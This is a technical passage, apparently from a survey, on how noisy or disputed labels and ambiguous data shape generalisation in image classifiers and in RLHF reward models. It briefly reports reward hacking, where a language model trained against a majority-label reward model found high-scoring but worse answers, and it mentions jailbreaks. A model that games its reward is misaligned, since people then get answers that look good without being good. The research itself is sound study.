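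The shortcut classifier has to memorise n(1 − s)(1 − 2η) more examples than the true classifier, where n is the number of examples, s is the fraction the shortcut works for, and η is the fraction of labels that noise flips. Qiao and Low's theorem uses this quantity. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the shortcut works for 99% of them. With clean labels, the shortcut classifier has to memorise 10 examples and the true classifier none. If noise flips a quarter of the labels, the numbers are 255 and 250. This halves the true classifier's advantage, and if it needs larger weights even before memorising anything, as Qiao and Low assume, training may now produce the shortcut classifier.

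In least squares, random label noise adds variance but doesn't change the average prediction. Here it changes which rule the model learns, and does so in the same direction in every run, so it adds bias when the data shifts and the shortcut stops working. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a similar problem in which a network has learned a spurious feature and memorised the exceptions, so training no longer pushes it to learn the true pattern.

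Qiao and Low's findings about the effect of more data seem to contradict those of Sanyal and colleagues, but the two simulations shift different things. Qiao and Low change how common each group is and leave the irrelevant features as they were. They find that more examples help, since the difference grows with n (from 5 to 50 if the dataset grows to 10,000), and in their simulation more data lowered the error on the rare groups despite the noise. Sanyal and colleagues shift the irrelevant features themselves, and found that more noisy examples made shifted accuracy worse. More data can move a model towards the right rule while also increasing the weight it puts on features that should have none.

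Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the training labels in real image datasets and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. In the versions marked "+", the training procedure was not given each image's group. The table shows the results for ordinary training as percentages.

| Dataset | Clean labels | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 61.4 |
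| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 88.1 | 63.1 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 | 65.4 |

These are large losses for 10% noise, but they can't be attributed to the shortcut alone, because a model would probably do worse on a small group with a tenth of its labels wrong even if no shortcut existed. Qiao and Low suspect that the shortcut problem is milder in practice than in theory, partly because networks pretrained on other images need few training steps and so memorise less.

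### Attempts at a remedy

Domain generalisation methods train models to handle unseen kinds of data, usually by comparing several training sources. One of them, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), penalises a network unless the same final layer is optimal for every source. Qiao and Low show that a strong penalty also discourages the network from memorising wrong labels, because memorised labels do not carry over between sources. On Colored MNIST with 25% wrong labels, networks trained with IRM had still not memorised most of them after 20,000 steps, whereas ordinarily trained networks had. As label noise increased, accuracy on out-of-distribution data also fell much more slowly with IRM than with ordinary training.

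The advantage disappeared on real images. On Waterbirds with 10% noise, ordinary training reached 61.4%, and the four special methods reached between 56.9% and 61.9%. No method was consistently best across datasets.

In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, Lu and Wang (2025) used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, and flipped 25% of the training labels. As an ordinary network trained for longer, it fitted more of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on the styles it had trained on stayed level, but its accuracy on the style left out of training gradually fell. This is what one would expect if fitting wrong labels is harmless until the data change, though longer training could also strengthen the network's reliance on shortcuts for reasons unrelated to the noise.

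The method freezes the network and trains small classifiers on six of its internal stages, since the earlier stages fit less of the noise. It treats the least confident examples as unlabelled. It then combines the classifiers using a statistical model designed for human annotators, which estimates how often each classifier confuses each pair of classes. Average accuracy on unseen styles was 83.7%, against 76.7% for ordinary training. However, an improved version of ordinary training reached 82.4% without the extra classifiers, so they account for only 1.3 points of the gain. On skin-lesion images divided by patients' age, the full method reached 69.5%, ordinary training 65.9% and the improved version 67.2%.

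All of these studies flip labels at random. Qiao and Low defend this as a model of inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the label, which is fair for some contested examples. But random flips also put wrong labels on obvious cases, and a network can fit those labels only by memorising them. When annotators disagree over sketches that could be dogs or horses, the noise is concentrated near the boundary between those two classes. Its effect on new data should then depend on how many of the new inputs lie near that boundary, and the random-flip experiments can't show this.

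The way a model memorises noise can also be benign. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that, in reasoning tasks, language models memorise wrong answers by reusing the circuits that solve the task and changing existing activations only slightly. The paper contrasts this with learning spurious features, which can cause large losses on shifted data.

### Wider models and thinly covered directions

Memorised label noise is not always dangerous under covariate shift. If it were, the largest models should be the most fragile, since they memorise most easily, but *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) proves nearly the opposite for a simple network with random, fixed weights in its first layer and a last layer fitted by ridge regression. Each label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the shift changes how much the inputs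 vary along each direction while their average stays at zero.

If the inputs have the same overall scale in training and testing, adding hidden units never increases the squared bias on shifted data. Past the interpolation threshold and without explicit regularisation, it also never increases the variance or the gap between shifted and unshifted error. In that regime, the shifted error is an exact linear function of the unshifted error as the width changes, for any amount of label noise. Label noise and memorisation alone therefore do not make the shifted error rise as the unshifted error falls.

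The formulas for very wide networks also show how fitted label noise affects predictions on new data. Let λ be the variance of the training inputs along some direction, and κ a constant that depends on the amount of data and regularisation. For each unit of variance in the new data along that direction, the squared bias is [κ/(κ + λ)]² and the variance of the predictions is proportional to κλ/(κ + λ)², with a factor that grows with the label noise.

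| Variance of training inputs along the direction | Squared bias | Prediction variance, before the noise factor |
|---|---|---|
| κ/10 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| κ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10κ | 0.01 | 0.08 |

In ordinary least squares, the variance grows without limit as the training data cover a direction less and less. In the wide network, it peaks at moderate coverage and falls as coverage shrinks further, because the network barely uses the directions with the least coverage. It underestimates their effect in every run, so its errors on new data along those directions come mostly from bias.

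Heavy label noise can make a seemingly easy shift worse than a hard one. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift easy if the new data vary mostly along directions that the training data cover well. In one of their examples, the easy shift could produce the larger error once the noise variance exceeded about 0.36, because the network had memorised more of the noise along those directions. Regularisation restored the expected order. For very wide networks, the best total regularisation, including the contribution of the network's own nonlinearity, equals the variance of the label noise whatever the shift. A practitioner who could estimate how much annotators disagree would then know roughly how strongly to regularise without seeing the new data. That holds for this model, where the shift can't line up against the fitted weights as it does in Sanyal and colleagues' simulation.

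### Averaging networks as a test

Averaging the predictions of many networks (an ensemble) removes variance but not bias, leaving bias plus irreducible noise. *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling* (Rath-Manakidis, Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2022) used the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities, which matches the average model in Heskes's decomposition.

In one experiment, image networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Six small networks averaged together, with about 11.1 million weights in total, had an error of 9.2%, against 13.1% for one network with about as many weights. Averaging reduced error most near the interpolation threshold, where variance should be highest.

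Rath-Manakidis and colleagues also compared ensembles whose members all trained on the same wrong labels with ensembles whose members each had fresh ones. Fresh wrong labels should help more, because networks that share a wrong label can make the same mistake. The improvement was significant but small, so most of the harm came from networks with different random seeds fitting the noise in different ways. This implies that, for contested data, averaging over seeds could undo much of the harm from single-vote labels without collecting more votes. Averaging might help less where disagreement is clustered, because networks could all learn the same mistaken pattern from neighbouring examples.

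The out-of-distribution tests used CIFAR-10.1 and two other image sets with the same ten classes. As an ensemble grew from one network to seven, its accuracy on shifted images rose linearly with its accuracy on familiar images, so the gain on familiar images predicted the gain on shifted ones. Accuracy levelled off on both. Most of the remaining error on shifted images is shared by the networks, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' measurements on corrupted images, where most of the extra error was bias.

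These OOD runs used clean labels, so they don't test what happens to memorised noise under shift. The invented example with 100 irrelevant features suggests that such a test could use averaging to separate memorised noise from a shared shortcut. If ten models each learn random weights from independently drawn wrong labels, averaging them shrinks the effect of a fixed shift from about 0.25 to 0.08. If all ten have learned the same shortcut, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

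## Divided human preferences in training language models

Developers of language models also train on judgements that have no settled answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The ambiguous examples here are pairs of answers on which annotators disagree. Some experiments use models in place of annotators.

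As RLHF trains for higher scores from the reward model, the language model's answers drift away from the ones the annotators compared, so the reward model inevitably has to score more and more out-of-distribution text.

### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. If the two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

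P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The split depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 means an even split, 0.41 means 60–40, and 2.2 means 90–10. The formula follows from assuming that each answer's appeal on a given occasion is its reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution.

Let Z be 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability that Z = 1. Training minimises −Z log p − (1 − Z) log(1 − p). *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this is logistic regression on differences in reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss but has no separate reward model. It replaces the reward with how much more likely the language model has become to write an answer since this training began.

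When annotators are almost evenly divided over a pair of responses, a label of 0 or 1 is a noisy target, with a variance of 0.24 for a 60–40 split. The loss makes this worse. When the label Z is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. A network large enough to fit every label will therefore push the two rewards far apart, in whichever direction one annotator happened to choose. If Z is 0.6, to match the split, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 and rises beyond it.

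Errors in the rewards also do more damage than errors in an ordinary classifier, because developers look for the answers with the highest scores, and those answers tend to be overrated. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer will be overrated by 1.77 on average.

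### Graded labels from a simulated crowd

Annotators can often report how strongly they prefer one response to another, as well as which one they prefer. Meta's Llama team recorded four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but for Llama 3 it merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, ask how useful such grades are.

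They let the label Z take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie. They assume that for every pair of answers, the average label over randomly chosen annotators equals z, the share of the whole population that prefers the first answer. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report on a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was one pound off. The ordinary one-vote label already satisfies the assumption, since it is 1 with probability z.

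The loss is linear in Z, so all labelling schemes that meet the assumption have the same expected loss, as with sampled votes and soft labels. They differ only in how much the labels vary around z. The table gives this variance when annotators always use one of the two grades nearest to z, out of the five grades 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

| Share preferring the first answer | Two grades (0 or 1) | Three grades (with ties) | Five grades |
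|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Liu, Pan and colleagues' theorem concerns *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise. Give each training example a random sign ε, find the model in the class whose losses line up best with the signs, and average the result over many draws:

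Rad = (1/n) E[ max over models of Σ εᵢ · lossᵢ ].

A class that can match any pattern of signs can also overfit. The theorem applies to two labelling schemes where the coarse label is the fine label plus random noise that averages to zero, as when a grade of 0.8 becomes 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. For any single model, the sum is a linear function of the labels, so the maximum over all models is a convex function of them. Adding zero-mean noise to the input of a convex function never lowers its average, so the finer scheme never has higher complexity than the coarser one. Complexity is lowest with exact shares and highest with one-vote labels.

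Like Menon and colleagues' result on distillation, this result concerns only an upper bound on the error, and the bound can fall without the error falling. The bound also assumes that the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs.

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested the idea by training small reward models, built on Llama (1 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), on about 77,000 pairs. The in-distribution test used 1,024 held-out pairs, and the out-of-distribution test used RewardBench, a collection of pairs about chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

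| Training labels | Llama, ID | Llama, OOD | Gemma, ID | Gemma, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three grades | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five grades | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact shares | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Replacing one-vote labels with exact shares removed 5% to 8% of the errors on familiar pairs and 23% to 26% of those on RewardBench. The theorem covers only the familiar pairs, where little changed. The least-squares formula explains the pattern better, because in that formula label noise does more harm on unfamiliar data. Allowing ties produced at least two-thirds of the out-of-distribution gain. This also fits the formula, because ties remove most of the scatter in labels on near-even pairs.

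Liu, Pan and colleagues took their labels from a model rather than from people. They treated the scores of a 27-billion-parameter reward model, which led the RewardBench ranking at the time, as the population's preferences and sampled every label from them at random, so their key assumption was true by construction. The raw scores implied near-unanimity on most pairs, so the researchers rescaled them until the typical split was between 60–40 and 70–30, to resemble real preference data. The experiment is therefore closer to distillation from a good teacher model than to a test with human labels.

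An annotator's grade could easily differ from the share of people who would prefer the same answer. Someone may choose "slightly better" because the difference is small, even though 95% of people would notice it and prefer the same answer. Recording that grade as 0.75 makes the label 0.2 too low every time. The squared bias of 0.04 is no larger than the variance of a single vote on the same pair (0.0475), but more data reduce only the variance. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. Annotators would then have to predict other people's opinions as well as give their own.

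### Pairs with no winner

Many pipelines discard ties because the one-vote loss cannot accommodate them. Liu, Pan and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share labelled as ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, OOD accuracy | Gemma, OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 76.7 | 84.9 |
| 50% | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 44.2 | 49.3 |

They conclude that including some ties in training helps, and accuracy on familiar pairs rose by up to 1.7 points. However, the out-of-distribution results show no clear trend, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.8 points. Training only on ties fails because a model can fit every label by giving all answers the same reward.

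Ties had a much clearer effect on the predicted probabilities. Without them, the cross-entropy against the simulated shares was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.69 a model would get by always predicting 50%. With 25% ties it was 0.33 and 0.60. This follows from the sampling rule, under which a pair with a 60% share becomes a tie four times out of five and otherwise a clear win for the popular answer. Without the ties, every remaining label on such a pair is a clear win for the popular answer, so the target is 1 instead of 0.6. Discarding ties therefore adds bias here, although it looks like a way to reduce noise.

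### Removing the pairs that a reward model disputes

Other researchers improve preference data by deleting pairs. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines five public datasets for DPO. The researchers scored every answer with an independent reward model and checked whether the answer marked as preferred scored higher. In four of the datasets, it scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth contains only programming tasks and had fewer conflicts, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot.

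They then built a new dataset from all five. They kept pairs in which the prompt was well written, the reward model also preferred the recorded winner, and that winner's score was high enough. The new dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the best original dataset. Training on it instead of that original raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.5 points across eight language models, and scores rose on nearly every benchmark.

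The filter against disputed pairs doesn't account for all of the improvement. Djuhera and colleagues' first version, with 170,000 pairs, relied on prompt quality and reward scores. It beat the best original dataset by only 0.2 points on Llama and did worse on two smaller models. Most of the improvement came after they added back 20,000 pairs on mathematics, programming and general questions, and they conclude that no single filter is enough. Nearly all the benchmarks have right answers, so they can't test whether the filtered data still represent people's differing tastes.

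Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, worked on a much larger scale, starting from 40 million pairs. People first checked a small set, and language models labelled more pairs by following those examples. A reward model trained on the results then filtered the remaining millions, keeping the pairs whose labels matched its predictions, and language models judged the rest. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the final 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

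In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding filtered pairs steadily improved it. Also training on discarded pairs with the recorded winner reversed improved the final models' results from 85.8 to 88.6.

### Mistakes or differences of opinion

When a reward model disagrees with a label, the label may be a mistake or may reflect a minority view. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, real preference labels reflect fatigue, unclear instructions and differences in expertise as well as ambiguity and conflicting values. The agreement rate does not show which of these causes the disagreement. Suppose people split 75–25 on every pair of answers and the dataset recorded one person's vote on each. A reward model that always ranked the popular answer first would agree with 75% of the labels, within the range that Djuhera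 and colleagues found, even if no annotator had made a mistake.

Filtering divided preference data has the same effect as majority voting with a very large panel. On a 60–40 pair, the filter deletes every label that favours the less popular answer, which removes the variance of the target but adds bias. Accuracy benchmarks reward this exchange because they measure only whether the model picks the more popular answer.

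In the Skywork project, reversing the labels on the discarded pairs helped, so many of those labels must have been wrong. If people had been evenly split on these pairs, the labels would have been random, and reversing them would have left them random. But by the standard of most benchmarks, a minority vote on a 60–40 pair is also wrong, so the result can't separate minority views from mistakes.

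Another experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues gives better evidence of annotator mistakes. They started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and had the same annotators curate three comparable sets of pairs. The set curated by looking only at the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 3.2 when they also followed a strict protocol that included searching the web for facts and having code run. Access to a search engine would not change people's tastes much, so a good part of the problem in these data was error that careful checking could correct.

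Heavy filtering may also make models worse at handling questions with several equally good answers. RewardBench 2, one of the seven benchmarks, has a section on such questions. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat all 12 rivals listed for that benchmark on the overall average, but nine of them did better on this section. Several of those rivals are much larger, so filtering may not be the reason.

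Judging the annotators instead of the pairs is another option. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study choices made by ordinary chatbot users, who have no particular reason to be careful. In their model, if a share p of people would prefer the first answer, user j chooses it with probability

1/2 + ηⱼ(p − 1/2),

where ηⱼ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1. If users choose the first answer 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive and divided 60–40. They may also agree completely but have an attentiveness of only 0.2. The votes are identical in both cases, so no analysis of the vote counts can tell them apart.

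Cai and Li avoid this problem by having two different language models write the two answers. If experts have established that the stronger model wins, say, 70% of the time, a user who picks it only half the time is probably not reading the answers. This method can keep contested pairs that attentive users have labelled, but it relies on all users having the same underlying preference between the two models. An attentive user who likes the weaker model's style just as much would look like someone who clicks at random, and the filter would remove that user's votes. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their preferences differ.

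### One reward for people who want different things

Even perfectly careful votes cause a problem if they depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

Suppose half of annotators want short answers and half want long ones. The first group values a short answer at 3 and a long one at −3, and the second group does the reverse. Everyone values a medium-length answer at 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group prefers short to medium 92% of the time and the second group 3% of the time, so medium wins 52% of the pooled votes against short. It beats long by the same margin, and short and long tie. A reward model can fit all of these shares exactly by scoring medium answers 0.09 higher than the other two.

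More votes would only make that 0.09 more precise. The reward has hardly any variance, yet it is badly wrong about each individual. It implies a 48% chance that a member of the first group prefers short to medium, when the true chance is 92%, which is a squared bias of 0.20. A language model trained hard on this reward would write medium-length answers for everyone, although nobody likes them best. This is defensible as a fair compromise, and may be the best choice if the language model must treat all users alike. But a model that could identify each user's group could give everyone the length they prefer.

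Pooled votes also lose most of the information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of people value one answer 3 points above another, and 40% value it 8 points below. The first answer wins 57% of the votes, although its average value is 1.4 points lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that hidden context contributes to failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

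Sometimes no single reward fits the pooled votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate set of values and fits one reward to everyone's choices. If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model trained only on the first two comparisons fits them perfectly, with a reward gap of 0.69 for each. The gaps add up to 1.39 between A and C, so the model predicts that 80% of people will prefer A to C, when only 33% do. The model has no error on the training pairs and no variance, but its squared bias on the new pair is 0.22.

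Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single reward. A wide distribution suggests hidden context, and a cautious developer can avoid answers that some people value very little. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a version in which each answer has a mean reward and a standard deviation, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because a gap of 0.36 between two answers' means predicts a 60–40 split in preferences if both standard deviations are 1, and so does a gap of 3.6 if both are 10.

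Two extra labels per answer, called anchors, fix the scale by recording whether the answer's quality passes a low and a high threshold. In one comparison, adding anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. However, the anchors came from strong outside models, one of which scored 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. Without anchors, the version with two numbers did about as well as an ordinary reward model, so much of the gain may come from the outside models' knowledge.

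### Training on real votes

Fang and colleagues also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on either annotators' vote shares or majority labels, and compared them on other datasets. This comes closer than the simulated crowd to testing whether soft labels for contested pairs help on new data. The table shows results for reward models of three sizes trained on MultiPref, a set of about 8,000 pairs with several human votes each. The test sets are RewardBench and PPE-P, the latter made up of real human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

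| Test and model size | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority | Brier, vote shares | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| RewardBench, 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| PPE-P, 1 billion | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| PPE-P, 3 billion | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
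| PPE-P, 8 billion | 60.4% | 59.9% | 0.234 | 0.275 |

Vote shares gave better probabilities in five of the six rows but improved accuracy in only three. This is roughly what the theory of soft labels predicts, and it is a much weaker result than the gain of about five points from simulated labels. Vote shares did better as the models got larger. The same happened with HelpSteer2, another set of human votes, where the smallest model was slightly less accurate with vote shares on both tests and the largest was more accurate on both. Larger networks may lose more from hard labels because they fit them more closely, but each figure comes from a single setting without a measure of chance variation. Fang and colleagues also discarded pairs with exactly even votes, so the most contested examples are missing.

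Fang and colleagues then used the MultiPref reward models to train a small language model, the stage at which unfamiliar answers matter most. The reward models trained on vote shares and on majority labels did about equally well at picking the best of several answers. During reinforcement learning, however, the quality of the language model's answers soon fell with the majority-label reward model. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, where a language model finds answers that score well without being good. The reward model trained on vote shares had smaller gaps between rewards, which may have left less to exploit. A reward model also judged the quality of the answers, so people might have judged the difference otherwise.

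*SHALA-LLM* applies reinforcement learning directly to vote distributions, though for classification and not for comparing answers. A language model with 7 billion parameters reads an example and writes out a probability for each label. Its reward is

(spread of the votes) × (1 − distance between predicted and actual vote shares),

where the spread is the entropy of the votes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that contested examples should count for more. On ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 votes per pair, the distance from the votes was 0.375 before training, 0.477 after training on majority labels and 0.181 with this method. Accuracy was 60%, 70% and 77%. Training on majority labels thus made the model better at naming the popular answer and worse at describing how people divide. The difference was largest on the most contested pairs.

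The weight on contested examples probably contributed less than the design suggests. The training algorithm samples several answers to each question, then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. All answers to one question share the same spread of votes and therefore the same weight, so the division almost cancels it. The version without the weight reached a distance of 0.192 and an accuracy of 74%. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, it came closer to the votes than the weighted version (0.449 against 0.465). If the software follows the published formulas, these differences are more likely due to chance than to the weighting.

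The main tests use the same datasets as the training, so they measure how well the model reproduces familiar kinds of disagreement, not how it performs on out-of-distribution data. Even on these datasets, the model's prediction for a single example can match the annotators' labels poorly. For one sentence pair about economists who had grown tired of theorising, 45% of annotators chose entailment, 38% contradiction and 17% neutral, but the trained model gave its highest probability, 0.50, to neutral.

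## Examples that fit more than one rule

A training set can be ambiguous even if nobody disputes its labels. The examples in this section are ambiguous because they fit more than one rule, like photographs in which every cow stands on grass.

### Colour and shape

Suppose every training image shows either a red square, labelled 1, or a blue circle, labelled 0. A model can classify by colour or by shape. Either rule correctly labels all new images of the same two kinds, so in-distribution bias and variance are zero. The out-of-distribution test consists of blue squares. The labeller had shape in mind, so the correct answer is 1.

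Let q be the share of training runs that settle on colour. Those runs output 0 for a blue square and the others output 1, so the average prediction is 1 − q, and

squared bias = q², variance = q(1 − q).

The squared bias and the variance add up to q, the error rate. If 10% of runs settle on colour, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. If 90% do, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is still 0.09. Two trained copies therefore disagree 18% of the time in both cases, although the procedure is usually right in the first and usually wrong in the second.

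The formula takes q as given, but a small linear model shows where it might come from. In this model, colour c, shape s and the label are each coded as +1 or −1 (which makes squared errors four times as large), and the prediction is w_c·c + w_s·s. Colour and shape always agree in training, so the labels determine only the sum of the weights, which must be 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the two features are identical in the training data. The difference w_s − w_c, which is the model's prediction for a blue square, therefore keeps its initial value regardless of the labels.

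If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.2, half of the runs lean towards shape and half towards colour. If colour is instead coded as +3 or −3, it becomes a stronger signal. Training from zero then gives w_c = 0.3 and w_s = 0.1, so the prediction for a blue square is −0.8, close to the wrong answer. With the same random starting weights, only about 2% of runs lean towards shape. Making colour more prominent in the input turns an error with a large variance into one that is mostly bias, without any change in the labels.

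*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* gives an example from epidemiology in which simulated data exactly follow a model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person is infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. It is 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 1.2 and D = 1. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started. A forecaster who always starts from the same value gets the same forecast, and any error in it is bias. Starting from random values turns part of the error into variance.

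### Runs that diverge

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times to measure how far training runs diverge on a real task. They changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI pairs, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

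The models scored between 0% and 66% on HANS inference pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The published figures also limit how much of the error can come from bias and how much from variance. Each pair has one right answer, so the mean error rate equals squared bias plus variance. The average variance per pair is at least the variance of the models' scores and at most m(1 − m), where m is the mean accuracy. The table gives these limits for four kinds of non-entailed pair.

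| What differs between the sentences | Lowest and highest accuracy | Mean | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% and 66% | 19% | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Noun taken from a prepositional phrase | 4% and 76% | 41% | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Noun taken from a pair joined by "and" | 12% and 72% | 45% | 0.30 to 0.53 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Passive sentence turned active | 0% and 4% | 1% | 0.98 to 0.99 | under 0.01 |

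The 100 models, all trained on the same labels, differ much more from run to run on sentences with swapped subjects and objects than on MultiNLI, but bias still makes up at least four-fifths of their error on the swapped sentences. On passive sentences, practically every run makes the same mistake, so the error is almost entirely bias.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two groups among these models. One did relatively well on the overlapping pairs and used syntax, while the other treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss in the space of possible weights. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training procedure favours many such regions equally, so the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a model reaches.

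Image classifiers trained on the same data can also generalise differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports results for 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings, accuracy was 25.9%, and two copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 16% for ImageNet.

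Both the variance and the total error roughly tripled or quadrupled on the unfamiliar images, so the new images did not simply turn bias into variance. The variance is half the disagreement rate, and the rest of the error is squared bias if the recorded labels are right. The variance is then 0.08 out of an error of 0.24 on ImageNet and 0.25 out of 0.74 on ObjectNet, about a third both times. For a larger model in the same study, the share is 23% on ImageNet and 26% on ObjectNet.

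Runs can also differ in how heavily they rely on one shortcut. The same researchers trained 100 BERT models to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then checked whether each model rated sentences about an occupation as closer to sentences about a woman or about a man. The correlation between this tendency and the share of the occupation's workers who are women ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

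### Runs that all choose the simple rule

In other experiments, every run learns the same rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes using it. They built images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half alone determined the label.

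Four standard image networks, trained on images containing both a digit and a vehicle, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Randomising the digits in the test images reduced their predictions to chance, while randomising the vehicles had no effect. The vehicles were learnable, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In an artificial dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive, the networks again used only the simple one.

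The preference for simple features can also raise bias on data like the training data. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the best rule based on the simple feature was right 95% of the time, while the complex features were perfectly reliable. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95%, although they reached 100% once the researchers removed that feature. Ensembles did not solve the problem, because every member relied on the same kind of feature.

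Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, extended the test to images made of four blocks, each from a different dataset and each enough on its own to determine the label. They found out which block a network used by randomising the other three. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best model on each test.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
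|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Best of 32 with different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Best of 32 with a diversity penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

Every network used only the digit, across 32 changes of seed and five repeats of the whole experiment. On test images where the digit indicates the wrong class, all of these networks are wrong, so the error is bias.

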